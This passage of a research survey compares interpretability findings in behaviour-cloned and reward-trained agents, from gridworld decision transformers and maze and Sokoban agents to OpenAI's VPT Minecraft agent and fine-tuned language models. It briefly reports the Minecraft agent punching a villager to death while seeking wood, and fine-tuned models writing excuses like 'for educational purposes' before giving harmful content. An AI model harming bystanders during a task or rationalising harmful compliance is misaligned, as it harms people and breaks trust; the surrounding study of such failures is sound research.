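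The transformer has one layer, with two attention heads and an MLP (a block that processes each token separately). It receives only the current state and the requested return. Its behaviour depends on the request:

| Requested return | Walls | Obstacles | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | avoids | does not avoid | avoids |
| 0 | avoids | avoids | avoids |
| 0.90 | avoids | avoids | enters |

A return of 0 means the agent survived until time ran out without reaching the goal. The network was less accurate when asked for a low positive return, which means reaching the goal slowly. When Bloom asked for 0.3, the network got closer to 0.8, probably because the recordings contained few such episodes.

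Bloom then ablated each component in turn. Without head 0, the network entered the goal from above even when the requested return was −1. Without head 1, it walked into obstacles at a requested return of 0.9. Without the MLP, it entered the goal from the left at −1. Each head affects behaviour in only one direction. Head 0, for example, keeps the network out of the goal at low requested returns but doesn't push it in at high ones. The network also uses different components to avoid the goal when approaching from different directions.

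Bloom explains obstacle avoidance in the most detail. The model leaves out the usual normalisation between layers, so each action's score is the sum of the components' contributions. When the square ahead is empty, head 1 attends to the requested return, whose vector favours "forward" over "right". When something blocks the way, the head attends to the state instead. This removes the requested return's push towards "forward", and the head's output now lowers that action's score. The MLP amplifies the effect.

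Part of this circuit depends on how the program represents objects, with one number for an object's type and another for its colour. For the square directly ahead, the network multiplies the type by 0.27 and the colour by −0.742, then adds the results. A positive sum favours moving forward, and a negative sum opposes it. A wall (type 2, colour 5) gives −3.17, an obstacle (type 6, colour 2) gives 0.14, and the goal (type 8, colour 1) gives 1.42. The direct path from input to output therefore opposes walking into walls but barely responds to obstacles, so the network needs head 1 to respond to them. Early versions of the network avoided the goal as well as the obstacles, which Bloom attributes to the obstacle's type number being three quarters of the goal's.

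Bloom describes the analysis as a proof of concept, and chose training settings to make the network easier to interpret. Bloom did not examine the PPO agent. The transformer probably did get one habit from the agent. It tends to move clockwise around the grid, and Bloom suspects that the agent had early success going that way.

Bloom thinks insights from decision transformers might transfer to other architectures if circuits are universal, meaning that different networks learn similar circuits for similar tasks. The obstacle circuit is unlikely to be universal because it depends partly on arbitrary type numbers. Even if circuits were universal across architectures, they might still differ between networks trained on recordings and those trained on reward. So the claim that the teacher also has this circuit rests only on argument.

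### MemoryDT and the object it has to remember

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* (2023) describes Bloom's next transformer, MemoryDT, whose task requires memory. The agent starts next to a key or a ball, walks down a corridor, and has to turn towards the matching object at the end. The teacher was a convolutional network with a memory, trained by PPO.

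Two thirds of the 24,000 recorded episodes came from the teacher running at a high temperature, which makes its choices more random. Raising the temperature from 1 to 5 turns odds of 100 to 1 into about 2.5 to 1. The recordings therefore mix competent and erratic behaviour from the same agent.

MemoryDT, which has three layers, goes to the matching object when the requested return is 0.9 and to the other object when the requested return is 0. In one of the four layouts, it turns round to look at the first object again before choosing, but only at 0.9. With a requested return of 0 in the same layout, it gives 88% probability to turning the wrong way, so it seems to have the information already. Bloom had no explanation for this at the time.

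In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (2023), Bloom and Bailey looked for the network's representation of the first object. MemoryDT turns each observation into a sum of learned vectors, one for each object at each position. The researchers took the vectors for keys and balls at positions where the first object can appear, and found the direction along which those vectors vary most. The vectors for keys lay on one side and those for balls on the other, whatever the object's position.

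This suggested that if the first object was a key, adding the vectors for balls at two other positions should make the network act as if the first object were a ball. In most cases, these decoys had 80% to 90% of the effect of replacing the object itself. Changing the activations along the direction had much the same effect. The decoys also worked on a second transformer trained on the same recordings, in some cases better than on the first.

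This finding transferred between two clones of one teacher, but the researchers did not test the teacher. They could do so without examining its internals, by adding the decoys to its observations. If the teacher ignored them, that would show that the clones had learned to recognise the object differently from the teacher. Bloom's list of future work includes comparisons with the teacher's action preferences and with a plain clone that receives no requested return.

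### A maze network and its cheese channels

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) analyses an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained with PPO to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

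The agent's choice between the cheese and the corner is partly predictable. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the two diverged, a simple model based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese". Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for path length, so cheese that is close but hard to reach can still attract the agent.

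The network has 15 convolutional layers. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. The researchers identified 11 channels by eye that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. This changed the most probable action at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, but also some other information.

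The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting one of 32,768 activations to a large value, after which the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they calculated the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to each target. This averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. An agent with a probability of 0.647 at every step has only a 1.3% chance of following a ten-step path without a detour, so these averages are not success rates. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

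Mini and colleagues made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. In tests on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector while the network ran made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and it often behaved as though the cheese were not there. Adding the vector had no effect. They also made a vector for the top-right corner. Adding it attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not drive the agent away.

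### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The cheese channels represent a destination, while *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found representations of a whole route in an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent trained by RL for 250 million steps on eight-by-eight boards with four boxes. It has no built-in model of the game and no search procedure. Its three recurrent layers each keep 32 numbers for every square and update them three times before each move.

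The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The labels came from what the agent later did. Probes that read only the 32 numbers for one square did far better than probes that read the board itself.

Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of intended routes. The maps often grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several routes growing at once. Sometimes a longer route replaced one that wouldn't work. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the probes' predictions improved over the 15 extra updates.

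To test whether the agent uses these maps, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long path. The agent normally chose the short path. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short path, and a direction vector to the start of the long path.

| Layer edited | Agent takes the long path | Same edit with random vectors | Box takes the long path | Same edit with random vectors |
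|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random vectors varied widely between repetitions, except for the boxes in layer 3, where the contrast is clearest. The plans also appeared in training at about the same time as the agent began to solve more levels after waiting. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a more ordinary convolutional architecture, so the recurrent layers may not be necessary for planning.

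### Transformers trained on solved mazes

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on mazes written as text. Each example lists the connections between neighbouring squares in random order, then the start, the target and the shortest path. The researchers describe the task as offline RL, but the network learns to predict the path, so this is behavioural cloning of a perfect solver.

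Their best network wrote exactly the right path in 82.4% of ordinary six-by-six mazes. In seven-by-seven mazes, larger than the fully connected ones it had trained on, its paths ended at the target 98.4% of the time, but only 29.7% of them crossed no walls. The network can write a step through a wall that an agent in a simulated maze could not take, so counting only arrivals would wrongly suggest that the network could solve the larger mazes.

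Linear probes could reconstruct most of the maze from the activations on a single token, the marker that opens the path. In the best networks, the probes were more than 90% accurate, though partly because the outer walls never change. A smaller network trained only on mazes without forks formed no clear map. These results are correlational because the researchers did not edit the maps.

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) edited the maps successfully. They trained sparse autoencoders on two new transformers, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes and differed in how they represented token positions. The second transformer represented each connection with a single feature, while the first used a separate feature for each connection plus one shared by all of them. This may explain why earlier attempts to edit the maps with probe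 directions had failed.

Turning on the feature for a connection could make a network plan a path through a passage that wasn't there. This worked more often than turning a feature off to close a passage. In the first transformer, adding a connection this way worked 35% of the time, even though the network failed when the text listed more connections than in training.

### The same tools on both kinds of network

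Probes and edits to activations gave meaningful results on both imitators and reward-trained agents, so these methods transfer. The findings are harder to compare because the researchers studied different representations. Spies and colleagues edited the network's representation of the maze layout, Mini and colleagues edited that of the target's location, and Bush and colleagues edited that of the route. An imitator might also represent its whole route in advance. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban probes could test this, because their labels require only a record of what the network did next.

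The edits also worked better in one direction than the other, but this doesn't distinguish the two kinds of network. Adding worked better than subtracting for maze connections and the top-right corner, while subtracting worked better for the cheese. Adding the cheese vector may do nothing because the network already detects the cheese as strongly as it can. Comparing how reliable the edits are would require making the same edit to both kinds of network and measuring success the same way.

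### Does a copy have the original's goal?

MemoryDT predicts the actions of an agent that was trained to reach the matching object. Some researchers would say that MemoryDT has that goal too, while others would say that it only simulates an agent with that goal.

On the simulator view, a network trained to predict recordings learns to continue them. Goals belong to the characters it generates, and the same network can generate characters with opposite goals. Bloom takes this view of decision transformers and calls MemoryDT an "agent simulator". With the same weights, MemoryDT goes to the right object or the wrong one depending on the requested return, so it is hard to say that the weights alone contain either goal.

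But RL agents can also switch between goals. The maze network was trained on reward, and it goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. An RL agent could also learn to take its goal as an input.

The simulator view is often paired with the assumption that a reward-trained agent has reward as its goal. Alexander Turner, who supervised the maze study, disputes this in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and that the resulting network need not represent reward or aim for it. The maze network fits this argument, since its input is an image of the maze with no reward in it, and it learned to approach cheese and a corner. Of the networks described here, only the decision transformers receive a reward figure as an input, and they learned by imitation.

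Bloom cites Turner's essay when discussing the first decision transformer. Early versions of that model avoided the goal because of how the program numbered the objects. A network's input format, as well as its training signal, can affect what it learns to pursue.

The main reply to the simulator view is that a good enough copy has to reproduce the computation. New Sokoban levels can't be solved by memorising old ones, so a clone that solved them as well as its teacher would need some way to find solutions. If it formed a plan and acted on it, calling the planning "simulated" would seem to add little. Leela's look-ahead shows that imitation can produce this kind of computation.

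This reply is strongest when the clone matches its teacher in every state. Recordings constrain a clone only in the states they cover, and even two networks that always act alike can compute their actions differently. If the maze agent were recorded only in mazes with cheese in the top-right region, a clone could copy every recorded move and still choose differently from the agent when the cheese was elsewhere.

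A model trained to copy several agents also has to infer which one it is copying, which none of the agents has to do. Suppose a third of the recordings come from a careful agent that makes a mistake in 1% of steps, and the rest from a careless one that makes a mistake in 40%. After five correct steps, an ideal predictor assigns a probability of 86% to the careful agent and 6% to a mistake on the next step. If a mistake then occurs, the probability of the careful agent falls to 13%, and that of another mistake rises to 35%. Even an ideal predictor therefore performs worse after making a mistake of its own, since the mistake is evidence that it is copying the careless agent.

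MemoryDT showed signs of this. When Bloom moved it off its usual route with a requested return of 0, its action probabilities spread out, as if it had switched to imitating the erratic agent. Training by reward doesn't encourage an agent to make this inference, and it rewards the agent for recovering.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) consider what happens when a language model that began as a predictor is trained further on reward from human feedback. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that the result is still a predictor, restricted to a subset of what it could predict before, and not a new agent. They call the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain". They think it is more likely to hold if training is highly path-dependent, meaning that the final network depends heavily on where it started. If training tends to reach the same kind of network from any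 starting point, beginning with a predictor gives less assurance that the result will still be one.

Korbak and Perez's Bayesian interpretation of KL-penalised training supports the hypothesis as a description of behaviour. But it specifies only output probabilities, which either a predictor or an agent could produce.

### Tests that would separate the views

The Sokoban agent is the best candidate for a controlled test. Researchers could record it, train a clone with the same architecture until it solved new levels about as often as the original, and run the same probes and edits on both. If the clone represented its future route, and followed an edited route as reliably as the original agent did, it would have copied the planning as well as the moves. If probes on the clone's activations predicted the route no better than probes on the board itself, the clone would probably be choosing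 its moves in another way. A second RL agent would serve as the baseline.

Forcing the clone to wait before acting would be a separate test. The teacher solves more levels after being forced to wait for five steps, and recordings of normal play contain no such waits. If the clone also improved, it could not have learned this by copying what the teacher does after a wait, so it would probably have learned a similar process of refining a plan. If the clone did not improve, that would be weaker evidence against such a process, since waiting might put the clone in unfamiliar states.

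The test for the maze agent would be to train a clone on recordings of it in standard mazes, then move the cheese. If the clone made the same choices between cheese and corner as the agent, it would have learned a similar mix of goals from recordings that barely distinguish the two. Otherwise, the agent's goals would be a poor guide to the clone's, even if both solved standard mazes equally well.

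Testing whether a clone infers which agent is acting requires a different comparison. Researchers could train one clone on a competent agent alone and another on a mixture of competent and erratic agents, then force both to make the same mistake. Any clone may do worse in unfamiliar states, so only a larger decline in the second clone would support the simulator view. A clone trained on a single competent agent has no worse agent to switch to, so the two views may predict the same behaviour.

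## A Minecraft agent that was first cloned and then trained by reward

In the video game Minecraft, players explore a world made of blocks, gather materials and craft tools. In 2022, OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT) project trained a network to play the game by cloning the behaviour of people in videos, then trained it further with RL. OpenAI published copies of the network from before and after the RL training. Two interpretability studies have examined VPT, but neither reports comparing the two versions, so for now we can only speculate about what the RL training changed.

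### Learning to play from videos

Videos of people playing Minecraft don't record which keys they pressed, so they can't be used directly for cloning. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, therefore first paid contractors to play while a program recorded their screens, key presses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers the player's action at each frame from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting the action from earlier frames alone. For example, if the inventory opens in the next frame, the player must have just pressed the inventory key. The model got 90.6% of key presses right on recordings it had not trained on, and its r² for mouse movements was 0.97.

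The researchers then collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web and filtered out unsuitable footage, which left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labelled these with actions, and a network with half a billion parameters learned to predict the labels from past frames only. This is ordinary behavioural cloning, except that the action labels were a model's predictions. In early versions, the clone often did nothing in more than 95% of frames, whereas people did nothing in 35%, so the team removed idle frames from the data.

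The resulting "foundation model" could chop down trees, turn the logs into planks and make a crafting table, which players need for most tools. But it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the contractors made 5.44. Prediction loss was again a poor guide to behaviour. The loss on the contractors' recordings began to rise after seven passes through the training data, but the clone's play did not get noticeably worse.

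Baker and colleagues then continued the cloning on two narrower datasets. After training on about 3,000 hours of web video from the start of new games, the clone made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model but showed no new skills. After training on about 420 hours of contractors building simple houses, it made 213 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model and began to make wooden and stone tools.

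### Adding a reward

In the RL stage, the agent's goal was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new game, a task that usually takes proficient players more than 20 minutes. The agent earned a reward for each item on the way, from 1/8 for a log to 8 for the pickaxe. To save computing power, the researchers used a smaller version of the network, with about 248 million parameters, and trained it for about 1.3 million episodes.

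| Starting point for RL | Reward per episode | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | almost none | occasional sticks, no reliable log collection |
| Foundation model | about 13 | mines iron ore and makes furnaces, but cannot smelt iron |
| Early-game clone | about 25 | makes a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| Early-game clone, no KL penalty | stalls early | logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables only |

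The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%. People given the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes and found diamonds in 15%, but they made the diamond pickaxe in 12%.

RL from random weights failed because the first reward is hard to find. Breaking one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions. Baker and colleagues estimate that a random policy has a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of doing this, or about 1 in 10¹⁸, even when it starts facing a tree. The training run contained only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ frames. Minecraft therefore doesn't provide a competent agent trained purely on reward to compare with the clone.

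The last row of the table shows how much the agent depended on staying close to the clone. The clone's training data included people smelting iron, but smelting brings no reward until the agent has ore and a furnace. Without a penalty for moving away from the clone, training on the early rewards probably erased such skills before they became useful.

This penalty was KL(clone‖policy), the direction that cloning minimises, whereas the earlier two-action example used KL(policy‖clone). In any state, the penalty changes the policy's weights in the same direction as distillation from the frozen clone would. The agent was therefore still learning to imitate the clone during RL, although the penalty's coefficient fell from 0.2 to about 0.03 over the run.

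### Memory in the reward-trained agent

In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) of an agent trained with RL to obtain a diamond pickaxe. They report success rates of about 80% for iron pickaxes, 20% for diamonds and 2% for diamond pickaxes. These rates match those of the agent trained from the early-game clone, so the checkpoint almost certainly came from that agent.

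The agent's memory covers 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, but making a diamond pickaxe takes it three to ten minutes. To find out how it keeps track of the task, Jucys and colleagues plotted how strongly each of its 64 attention heads attended to each remembered frame. Taken together, the heads always attended to the last three or four frames. They also attended to a few key frames from further back, such as the moment when a block of stone broke or a message announced a new tool. The researchers suggest that the agent uses the key frames to identify which part of the task it has reached, but call this speculative.

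They then interfered with the agent's memory. When they reset it at every step, the agent barely managed to chop one log and couldn't craft anything. When they replaced 128 frames with plain red while the agent was chopping a tree, the probability of attacking returned to nearly 100% within a few frames, but the probabilities for camera movements took much longer to recover. One attention head attended to every fourth frame even when they showed the agent the same image 1,000 times, so this pattern doesn't come from changes in the images.

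Steering had a strong but crude effect. The researchers subtracted the activations for an empty field from those for a tree and added three times the difference while the agent played. The agent kept punching the air with no trees nearby. With the sign reversed, it didn't punch a tree right in front of it. The agent that punched the air also lost some of its other abilities.

### A head linked to attacking

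*Mining the Diamond Miner*, an earlier study by Joseph, Zholus and colleagues (2023), looked for circuits involved in diamond mining and its subtasks. It found an attention head that encodes the attack action, but ablating the head had little effect on the agent's performance. Jucys and colleagues identify this head as head 9 in the first layer. In their own experiment, they set each of the 8,192 outputs of the attention heads to zero, one at a time, in every frame of a 15-second recording. In the frame they show for the first layer, the outputs that most influenced attacking belonged to the same head.

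The abstract of the 2023 study doesn't name a checkpoint, but it describes an agent with human-level skill at many Minecraft tasks. That fits the reward-trained versions much better, since the clones got no further than stone tools. The match on head 9 doesn't show which version the study used. RL starts from the clone's weights and doesn't reorder the heads, so head 9 could have the same role in both.

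A head can affect the score for attacking without changing what the agent does. Suppose ablating the head lowers the log odds of attacking by 2. If the probability of attacking was 50%, it falls to 12%. If it was 99.99%, which is typical when a tree is right in front of the agent, it falls only to 99.93%. This is consistent with Jucys and colleagues' finding that ablating single outputs had a meaningful effect only when the agent was uncertain.

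They argue that this pattern is not just a result of how probabilities scale, because log probabilities gave almost the same picture. But log probabilities also hardly change near 100%, and in the example they move only from −0.0001 to −0.0007. Log odds would be a better measure, especially for comparing the agent with its clone. If RL made the policy more certain, a head with the same role in both would seem less important after RL because it would have a smaller effect on probabilities.

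### The villager under the leaves

Villagers are computer-controlled characters, and some wear brown. Jucys and colleagues suspected that the agent might recognise trees by unreliable cues, so they looked for villagers standing under leaves. The agent sometimes attacked these villagers but stopped when they ran away. The researchers then replaced a tree's trunk with a villager, held in place by invisible blocks. In roughly 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches.

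They conclude that the agent mistakes the villager for a tree trunk. Two visualisations support this. When a tree was far away, the agent's output seemed to depend more on its leaves than on its trunk, and one image-processing layer did not clearly separate the villager from the tree. But they don't report how often the agent attacks a motionless villager in the open, or one in different clothes, so we can't tell how much the leaves and the colour each contribute.

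The agent does seem to detect some difference. When the researchers blocked any attack with a probability below 99%, it left the villager alone and chopped a real tree. (It later got stuck trying to dig through grass, so this is not a practical fix.)

Jucys and colleagues call the case goal misgeneralisation, like that of the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. But their own explanation suggests an error in object recognition. If the agent mistakes the villager for a tree trunk, its goal is still to get wood.

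### Demonstrations, reward or both

The agent that attacked the villager was trained with both cloning and RL, so its behaviour alone doesn't show which of them caused the error.

The demonstrations alone could explain why the agent attacks villagers. In the videos, a player hitting something brown under leaves is nearly always chopping a tree, so a clone could learn to rely on those cues. Some players may also attack villagers on purpose, in which case the clone would be copying them correctly.

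The reward could also be enough to explain the error. The agent gets a reward for collecting logs and no penalty for hurting a villager, so attacking one only wastes time. Nearly every episode begins with a search for wood, which could strengthen a tendency to attack anything that resembles a tree. Motionless villagers under leaves must be very rare in normal play, so neither cloning nor reward training would have done much to correct the error.

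Alternatively, cloning may have produced the confusion and RL may have produced the persistence. An agent that attacks with 99% probability at each frame has only a 55% chance of completing the 60 consecutive attacks needed to break a log. At 99.99%, the chance is 99.4%. Training by reward therefore favours an agent that keeps attacking once it has started. The clone might hit the villager a few times and wander off, while the reward-trained agent might continue until the villager is dead.

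If the clone already attacks villagers, changing the reward might only suppress the behaviour, and every agent built on that clone could inherit the confusion. Jucys and colleagues also tried Steve-1, an agent that extends VPT to follow written instructions. Told to chop trees, it spent several minutes destroying a village house. They don't say which VPT weights Steve-1 started from, so this result doesn't show whether the problem began with the clone.

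### Comparing the released checkpoints

The code repository for OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) includes the weights needed to test whether analysis of a cloned policy still holds after RL. At the width used for RL, it has the foundation model, the early-game clone, and the agents trained by RL from each, which gives two before-and-after pairs with the same architecture. It also has an agent trained by RL from the house-building clone, but includes that clone only at a larger width.

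The behavioural test would put all four checkpoints in front of the villager and record how often each hits it and how often each kills it. With 200 episodes per checkpoint, a drop from 30% to 15% would be about 3.6 standard errors, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. Jucys and colleagues say a full episode takes about 15 minutes of processor time, so the whole test would take about 200 hours. The clones also chop fewer trees in general, so the test needs a control with a real trunk in the villager's place. Without it, a clone that merely attacks less could appear to recognise villagers.

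A second test would replay the same recorded frames to every checkpoint and compare the log odds of attacking, so that differences in where each agent goes don't affect the comparison. Jucys and colleagues found that their agent gives identical probabilities when it sees the same sequence again, so the results would be exactly repeatable. Recordings from both the clones and the RL agents would be best, because either kind of agent may respond oddly to situations that only the other gets into.

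If the clones attack the villager as often as the RL agents do, compared with how often each attacks real trees, the demonstrations are enough to explain the error. If only the RL agents attack it, the RL stage created the problem. If the clones hit it a few times and the RL agents kill it much more often, that would support the mixed explanation. The same replayed frames could show whether head 9 has the same role before and after RL, and whether a steering vector made from the clone also works on the agent.

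This would be a controlled comparison of two stages of training, but not of cloning and RL as alternatives, because RL added new experience as well as a reward. Baker and colleagues also trained each model only once, and Jucys and colleagues expect that retraining VPT from different random weights could change how it treats the villager.

### Robot policies before and after reinforcement learning

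Robotics researchers have begun to compare the two methods more directly. Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements and usually learn by cloning demonstrations. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested what RL adds to one such model, OpenVLA, on a simulated task of picking up an object and putting it in a container.

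OpenVLA had already been trained on a large collection of robot demonstrations. The researchers trained it on 140 more from their own task, then with PPO for about 42 hours on one graphics processor. The extra demonstrations roughly halved the practice it needed, but it eventually reached a similar return without them. This differs from VPT, where RL from random weights failed, because OpenVLA was already a clone even without the extra demonstrations.

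Liu and colleagues compared PPO with supervised training on demonstrations. They tested both kinds of policy in conditions missing from training, including nine new objects, 16 new containers and five new table settings. PPO had a large advantage when the robot or objects started in new positions or an object moved partway through the task, and a moderate one for new objects and instructions. The two did about equally well with new backgrounds, textures and image noise. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a trade-off, because online RL requires much more resources than supervised training.

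We would expect the large gain with new positions if RL helps by letting the policy practise recovering from its own mistakes. Training a policy with DAgger would test whether that practice is enough without a reward. RL's lack of an advantage on visual changes suggests that it would not reliably correct a visual confusion inherited from a clone. This may apply to the villager, which is also an unfamiliar sight, but the robot and Minecraft experiments are so different that the comparison is only a loose one.

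Liu and colleagues measured only behaviour, whereas *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how RL changes the internals of cloned robot policies that generate movements by gradually refining random noise. It finds that one part of the change, the "shift updates", encodes whether the robot succeeds at a task and how different tasks are related. Steering with these updates further improved the final policy. In these robots, model diffing can therefore isolate RL changes that are useful for controlling behaviour. VPT outputs key presses directly and lacks the components this study focused on, so researchers would have to look for the corresponding changes elsewhere in its network.

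## Language models fine-tuned on examples and by reward

Nobody has reported a before-and-after comparison for VPT, but several groups have made one for language models. They train one copy of a model by SFT and another by RL, often on the same questions, and compare both with the original. Because the copies start out identical and train on the same task, these comparisons are more controlled than most of the earlier ones. But the SFT copy usually learns from a stronger model's answers and the RL copy from its own, so the two differ in training data as well as training signal.

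Most of these studies use an RL algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if the final result is right and 0 if not. The algorithm multiplies each answer's update by its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

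### New rules for a familiar task

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained copies of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, either on examples or by reward, and then tested them under different rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model was trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and tested with relative ones such as "slightly left". The prompt always stated the current rule. Both kinds of training started from the same lightly fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computation.

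| Score under the new rule (%) | Starting model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The navigation scores are accuracies per step. Choosing at random among a few directions would score better than 1.3%, so the SFT copy probably kept answering with compass directions rather than losing its ability to navigate.

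Lin (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, supports this reading. Models trained by SFT on one fixed set of instructions kept using the old meanings, but those trained on varied instructions adapted well to new ones. Varying the instructions resembles moving the coin in some CoinRun levels. Adding chain of thought (written reasoning steps) to the examples helped with harder problems, such as card games with five cards. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on Lin's tests. However, Chu and colleagues' RL copy also trained under only one rule and still performed better under the new one, so lack of variety can't be the whole explanation.

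Part of the RL copy's advantage came from practice at correcting itself. In Chu and colleagues' setup, a program checks each answer and the model can try again. Training with up to ten attempts raised the score under the new card rule by 5.99 points, while training with a single attempt raised it by 0.48 points.

RL also depended on the SFT that came before it. RL failed when it started directly from the pretrained model, whose rambling answers gave the program nothing to reward. It also couldn't restore performance under the new rule when it started from a copy that had received too much SFT, so damage from a cloning stage can persist through RL.

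### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 released models and found that gains in mathematics carried over to other tasks more often after RL than after SFT. They then trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT they used a larger model's reasoning, filtered to keep only correct solutions, and for RL they rewarded only correct final answers.

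| Average score (%) | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks with little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores they give average 51.0.)

The SFT copy's fall on the last group may not reflect lost knowledge. On HaluEval, which asks for yes-or-no judgements about whether a text contains false information, its score fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. That is so far below chance that the copy must often have failed to answer in the required form. Its style had certainly changed. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, the SFT copy and the starting model ranked 158 tokens in the copy's response differently, including many instances of "Wait" and "Hmm". The RL copy's response had 14 such tokens. Longer responses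 contain more tokens that can differ, so these counts exaggerate the contrast.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the weak transfer after one pass through a similar dataset, then kept training. Scores outside mathematics often fell at first but later recovered. After eight passes through about 20,000 examples, the same Qwen model improved from 44.1% to 63.3% on science questions, from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming and from 64.2% to 68.9% on following instructions. Repetition mattered as well as the number of updates. With 640 updates in each case, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science questions, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%.

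The results also depended on the data and the model. SFT on a dataset of lower-quality solutions cut the programming score to 20.4%, and weaker models gained little from good data. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, found that training on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 gave a lower training loss than training on reasoning from gpt-oss-120b, but worse generalisation. They improved generalisation by removing examples that often branch into new lines of reasoning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also proposes filtering the training data for models that process images.

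SFT can generalise when the examples are varied and good and the training is long enough, so "SFT memorises" is too broad. But Ren and colleagues did not train a matching RL copy, so their results don't show that SFT generalises as well as RL. Their SFT copies also became more likely to comply with harmful requests. In their reasoning, the models wrote excuses such as "for educational purposes" and then gave the harmful content. This happened much more after training on full reasoning than after training on final solutions alone, even though all the examples were about mathematics.

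### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets when it learns a new task by SFT and by RL. They trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and copies of the robot policy OpenVLA on picking up a can. At the same level of performance on the new task, the RL copies kept much more of their earlier ability than the SFT copies. The reward had no KL penalty, so an explicit penalty doesn't explain the difference.

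KL(starting model‖tuned model), measured on the new task's questions, predicted forgetting. A curve based on this number explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small network that could be trained to completion. The small network had learned to recognise clothing and then learned to tell odd digits from even ones, where any digit of the right parity counted as correct. In this network, the size of the changes in weights or activations explained only 34% to 58% of the variation.

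Their explanation is that many different policies can solve a task, and RL tends towards one near its starting point. Suppose a model gives right answer A with probability 30%, right answer B with 10%, and wrong answers otherwise. If we sample its answers and keep only the right ones, 75% will be A and 25% will be B. Of all the distributions that are always right, this one has the smallest KL(new‖old), log 2.5, or about 0.92. SFT on a dataset in which every answer is B also trains the model to be always right, but with a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3.

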